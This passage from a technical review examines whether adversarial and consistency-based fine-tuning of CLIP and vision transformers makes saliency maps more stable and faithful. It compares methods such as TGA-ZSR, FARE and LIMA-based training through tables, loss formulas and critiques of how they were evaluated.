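| 4/255 | 60.99% | 61.16% | 33.14% | 32.38% |

Gong and colleagues write that even the smallest budget makes the maps much easier to interpret. It lowers average clean accuracy by less than three points, and most of that drop comes from EuroSAT's satellite images, where accuracy falls from 62.7% to 31.6%. Anyone who works with images unlike those in ImageNet should probably check accuracy on their own data first. The smallest budget also gives little protection, as the 7% shows, and the evidence that it improves the maps consists of example pictures.

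The two methods have almost the same accuracy and produce similar maps. Grad-CAM's highest point lay on the object in 74.3% of images for Gong and colleagues' encoder and in 70.1% for FARE. Most of the improvement over plain CLIP therefore seems to come from adversarial fine-tuning itself, with the special penalty adding a little.

Leaving out the captions also made the simple gradient worse at locating objects. When Gong and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 on COCO with the original caption-based objective, the simple gradient hit the object in 49.1% of images, compared with 28.9% for the version without captions. Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP differed by only one to three points between the two versions. However, the caption-based encoder averaged 48.9% on clean images, compared with 57.5% for the version without captions.

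### Are the new maps truer?

According to Gong and colleagues, the original CLIP relies on patterns people can't understand, and fine-tuning makes it rely on more understandable ones. If so, the original model's messy gradient maps may have been accurate. Fine-tuning then gives a cleaner map of a different model, which is useful to someone deploying the new encoder but doesn't explain why the old one failed.

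They also use ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all the images, trains a new network on what is left and records how far its accuracy falls. Accuracy falls faster with maps from the fine-tuned encoder. But the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, so ROAR shows that the marked pixels carry information about the class, not that the encoder used them. For example, a map that outlined the object would do well even if the encoder had used the background.

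The same difficulty appeared in a small user study. Twenty people saw four Grad-CAM maps for each photograph, one for each candidate label, and had to pick the map for the correct class without seeing the labels. When the model had classified the photograph correctly, they were right 73% of the time with the original encoder and 74% with the fine-tuned one. When the model had been wrong, the figures were 40% and 65%. Better maps helped people overrule the model, which is a benefit, but only because the map for the true class looked good even though the model had preferred another class. Participants also often simply chose the sparsest map. With five photographs per condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

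### Tying attacked maps to clean ones

Yu and colleagues make the map part of the training objective. Having seen heat move in attacked images, they reason that CLIP should become more robust if training keeps the heat in place. Their method, TGA-ZSR (Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Robustness), uses patch–text similarity maps for the true label. Let $A_\theta$ be the map from the encoder in training, $A_0$ the map from the original CLIP, $x$ a clean image and $x'$ its attacked version. For one image the loss is

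$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\,\lVert A_\theta(x')-A_0(x)\rVert+\beta\,\lVert A_\theta(x)-A_0(x)\rVert .$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, which teaches the encoder to classify attacked images correctly. The second pulls the attacked image's map towards the original CLIP's map for the clean image. The third stops the maps of clean images from drifting during training.

Yu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 1/255, and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. PMG-AFT, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, keeps the features of attacked images close to those of the original CLIP.

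| Method | Clean images | 100-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 43.4% | 28.8% | 28.3% |
| TeCoA | 45.8% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| FARE | 59.9% | 18.3% | 19.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.6% | 32.5% | 30.8% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.4% | 42.1% | 30.9% |

TGA-ZSR leads by almost ten points under the gradient attack but by only 0.1 points under the stronger AutoAttack. It loses eleven points between the two attacks, while the other trained models lose less than two (FARE even gains, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable). Such a gap usually means that the weaker attack missed effective perturbations. Yu and colleagues also used a smaller $\beta$ for the AutoAttack test, so the two figures come from different versions of the model. They acknowledge that the improvement against AutoAttack is limited. TGA-ZSR is still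 useful, because it matches PMG-AFT under AutoAttack and, with the original $\beta$, is ten points more accurate on clean images.

Gong and colleagues' later encoder kept 46.3% under the first two attacks of AutoAttack at 2/255, twice the budget in the table. But they used a larger model, trained it on ImageNet with four times the budget, and tested it on somewhat different data, so these results don't show which method is better.

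### Did the aligned maps cause the robustness?

To see what each loss contributes, Yu and colleagues added them one at a time.

| Training | Clean images | 100-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 45.0% | 29.5% |
| Plus aligning attacked maps | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| Plus keeping clean maps in place | 56.5% | 42.0% |

The loss that corrects the shift in the map adds 2.3 points of robust accuracy, while the loss that uses only clean images adds 10.3. This suggests that the shift is not the main reason the model fails. The clean-image loss plausibly helps by keeping the whole encoder close to the original CLIP, much as FARE and PMG-AFT do by other means. Part of its gain may also disappear under AutoAttack, for which the paper doesn't report this breakdown.

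In a class-token model, the final patch outputs don't enter the match score, so training can stabilize a similarity map by adjusting only the last layer's patch outputs, without affecting the prediction. Such training can help the prediction only to the extent that it changes the earlier layers, which the patches and the class token share.

Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the similarity map with a gradient-based one, Grad-CAM, and got 29.5% accuracy under attack and 45.0% on clean images. The classification loss alone gives the same two numbers to within 0.05 points, so aligning Grad-CAM maps added almost nothing. They still take the results as support for the general approach, because they are close to PMG-AFT's. They don't specify which layer they used for Grad-CAM. If they used the final patch tokens, which have no gradient in this encoder, every map would have been blank and the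 two extra losses would have been zero from the start. If they used another layer, this is a fairly direct case of training on map stability without any gain in robustness.

A fair test would compare TGA-ZSR with a version that keeps the encoder just as close to the original CLIP by matching something other than maps, such as the embeddings of clean images. If both versions were equally robust, the robustness would not depend on the maps.

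### Training at a high learning rate

The methods described so far add a loss or an attack to training. Mehrpanah and colleagues change only the learning rate. They argue that training with large steps settles in regions of low curvature, so they use the highest learning rate at which training doesn't diverge, and call this implicit curvature regularisation. They compare it with several alternatives on the ten-class Imagenette dataset. Sensitivity here is the largest distance an attack can produce between the gradient maps before and after the attack, with each map scaled to length one, so lower is better.

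| Training | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67% | 0.11 | 77% | 0.61 |
| High learning rate | 73% | 0.07 | 83% | 0.10 |
| Explicit penalty on the gradient | 74% | 0.08 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 68% | 0.08 | 78% | 0.21 |
| Smoother activations, swapped in after training | 59% | 0.06 | 10% | 0.00 |

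On ResNet-50, the high learning rate does as well as the explicit penalty, which takes about four times as long to train. The attack turns the average gradient map by about 6° instead of 35°. The vision transformer had much less room to improve, since its map turned by only about 6° before and now turns by 4°. The attack may have been weak. It took ten steps of 0.01 within a radius of 1, so if both numbers use the same measure of distance, it covered at most a tenth of the allowed distance.

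The last row is the clearest example of a stable map with no value. Replacing the activation functions of a trained ResNet-50 with smoother ones gives a sensitivity of 0.00, the best in the table, but reduces accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues make this point too, which is why they report accuracy next to sensitivity.

The benefit of higher learning rates often doesn't extend to raw attention maps. Higher rates make the query and key matrices grow, which lets attention concentrate on fewer patches and shift more. Mehrpanah and colleagues recovered the improvement by replacing softmax with a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to one, though only with some activation functions. This change rules out reusing pretrained weights, so it can't stabilize the maps of an existing CLIP model. The learning-rate method is also limited, because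 all the evidence for it comes from networks that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained from scratch on small datasets. Whether a short fine-tuning run at a high rate would stabilize CLIP's maps is unknown, but testing it would take little compute.

### Consistent maps under flips and rotations

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of change to the image, such as flipping it. The heat map should change in the same way, so $H(t(x))\approx t(H(x))$ for a transformation $t$. They argue that training on this condition makes sense only if the map is faithful, and they don't trust Grad-CAM or similar methods for this.

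Their training signal comes from a search method called LIMA. It divides the image into 16 regions, starts from a black image and adds one region at a time, always the one that best supports the model's prediction. It stops when the chosen regions alone bring the predicted class to a score of 0.7. The result is an ordered list of regions $r_1^*,\dots,r_k^*$. Training then transforms the image and requires the same regions, in their new positions, to win the search at every step. With $q_i(r)$ for the score that region $r$ would get at step $i$, each losing candidate $r$ adds

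$$\max\big(0,\;q_i(r)-q_i(r_i^*)+m\big)$$

to the loss, so the right region has to win by a margin $m$. A second term requires the full list to reach the stopping score again. Jiao and colleagues apply this only to images that the model classifies correctly and confidently, and for which the chosen regions are small.

On a ViT-B/16 classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, training raised the stability score from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 93.3%. The score is the overlap (IoU) between the regions that LIMA finds before and after a horizontal flip, with a penalty when the two regions together cover more than two-thirds of the image. This penalty favours small regions, and training shrank the average region from 55% of the image to 24%, 31% or 37%, depending on the table. Two regions in unrelated places would score about 0.08 at the original size and between 0.14 and 0.23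 at the new one. Much of the increase could therefore come from the regions getting smaller. The preprint still contains drafting notes about a missing metric name and missing numbers, so the results may change.

Insertion and deletion scores also improved a lot (from 0.45 to 0.68 and from 0.14 to 0.05), but those tests also used LIMA maps, and the training loss rewards almost the same quantity that the scores measure. Grad-ECLIP is a more independent check. The share of its maps that hit the object fell from 86.6% to 86.4% on ViT-B/16 and rose from 49.1% to 55.9% on ViT-L/16. The training may have helped the larger model, but it affects gradient-based maps much less consistently than LIMA maps.

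Jiao and colleagues' comparison with other methods gives better evidence on whether stable maps make a model robust. They fine-tuned the same kind of classifier in several ways and tested each version on corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual poses and settings. The methods they compared include GC and CGC, which train the model to produce consistent maps, in this case Grad-ECLIP maps. They also include R2ET, which is designed to make explanations stable, and CLIP-AFT, Gong and colleagues' method.

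| Fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy | Error on corrupted images (lower is better) | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.2% | 42.0 | 36.6% |
| GC | 82.5% | 39.8 | 38.8% |
| CGC | 82.5% | 39.0 | 39.1% |
| R2ET | 77.2% | 47.1 | 32.2% |
| CLIP-AFT | 79.8% | 44.5 | 33.6% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 82.6% | 38.8 | 40.9% |

Evidently, neither stable maps nor robust predictions guarantee the other. GC and CGC made the classifier more robust, but in the 100-class test their LIMA stability was 0.14 and 0.13, no better than the untreated model's 0.14. R2ET and CLIP-AFT, which aim for steadier or cleaner maps, made the classifier less robust than ordinary fine-tuning did.

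This comparison concerns image classifiers and natural changes to the image. Gong and colleagues' fine-tuning does raise CLIP's accuracy under adversarial perturbations, from 0% to 33% at a budget of 4/255, and it also makes Grad-CAM maps more stable under noise. Low sensitivity of the embedding to small pixel changes would produce both effects, so neither has to cause the other. Such an encoder's prediction may still change when the photograph shows a chair lying on its side.
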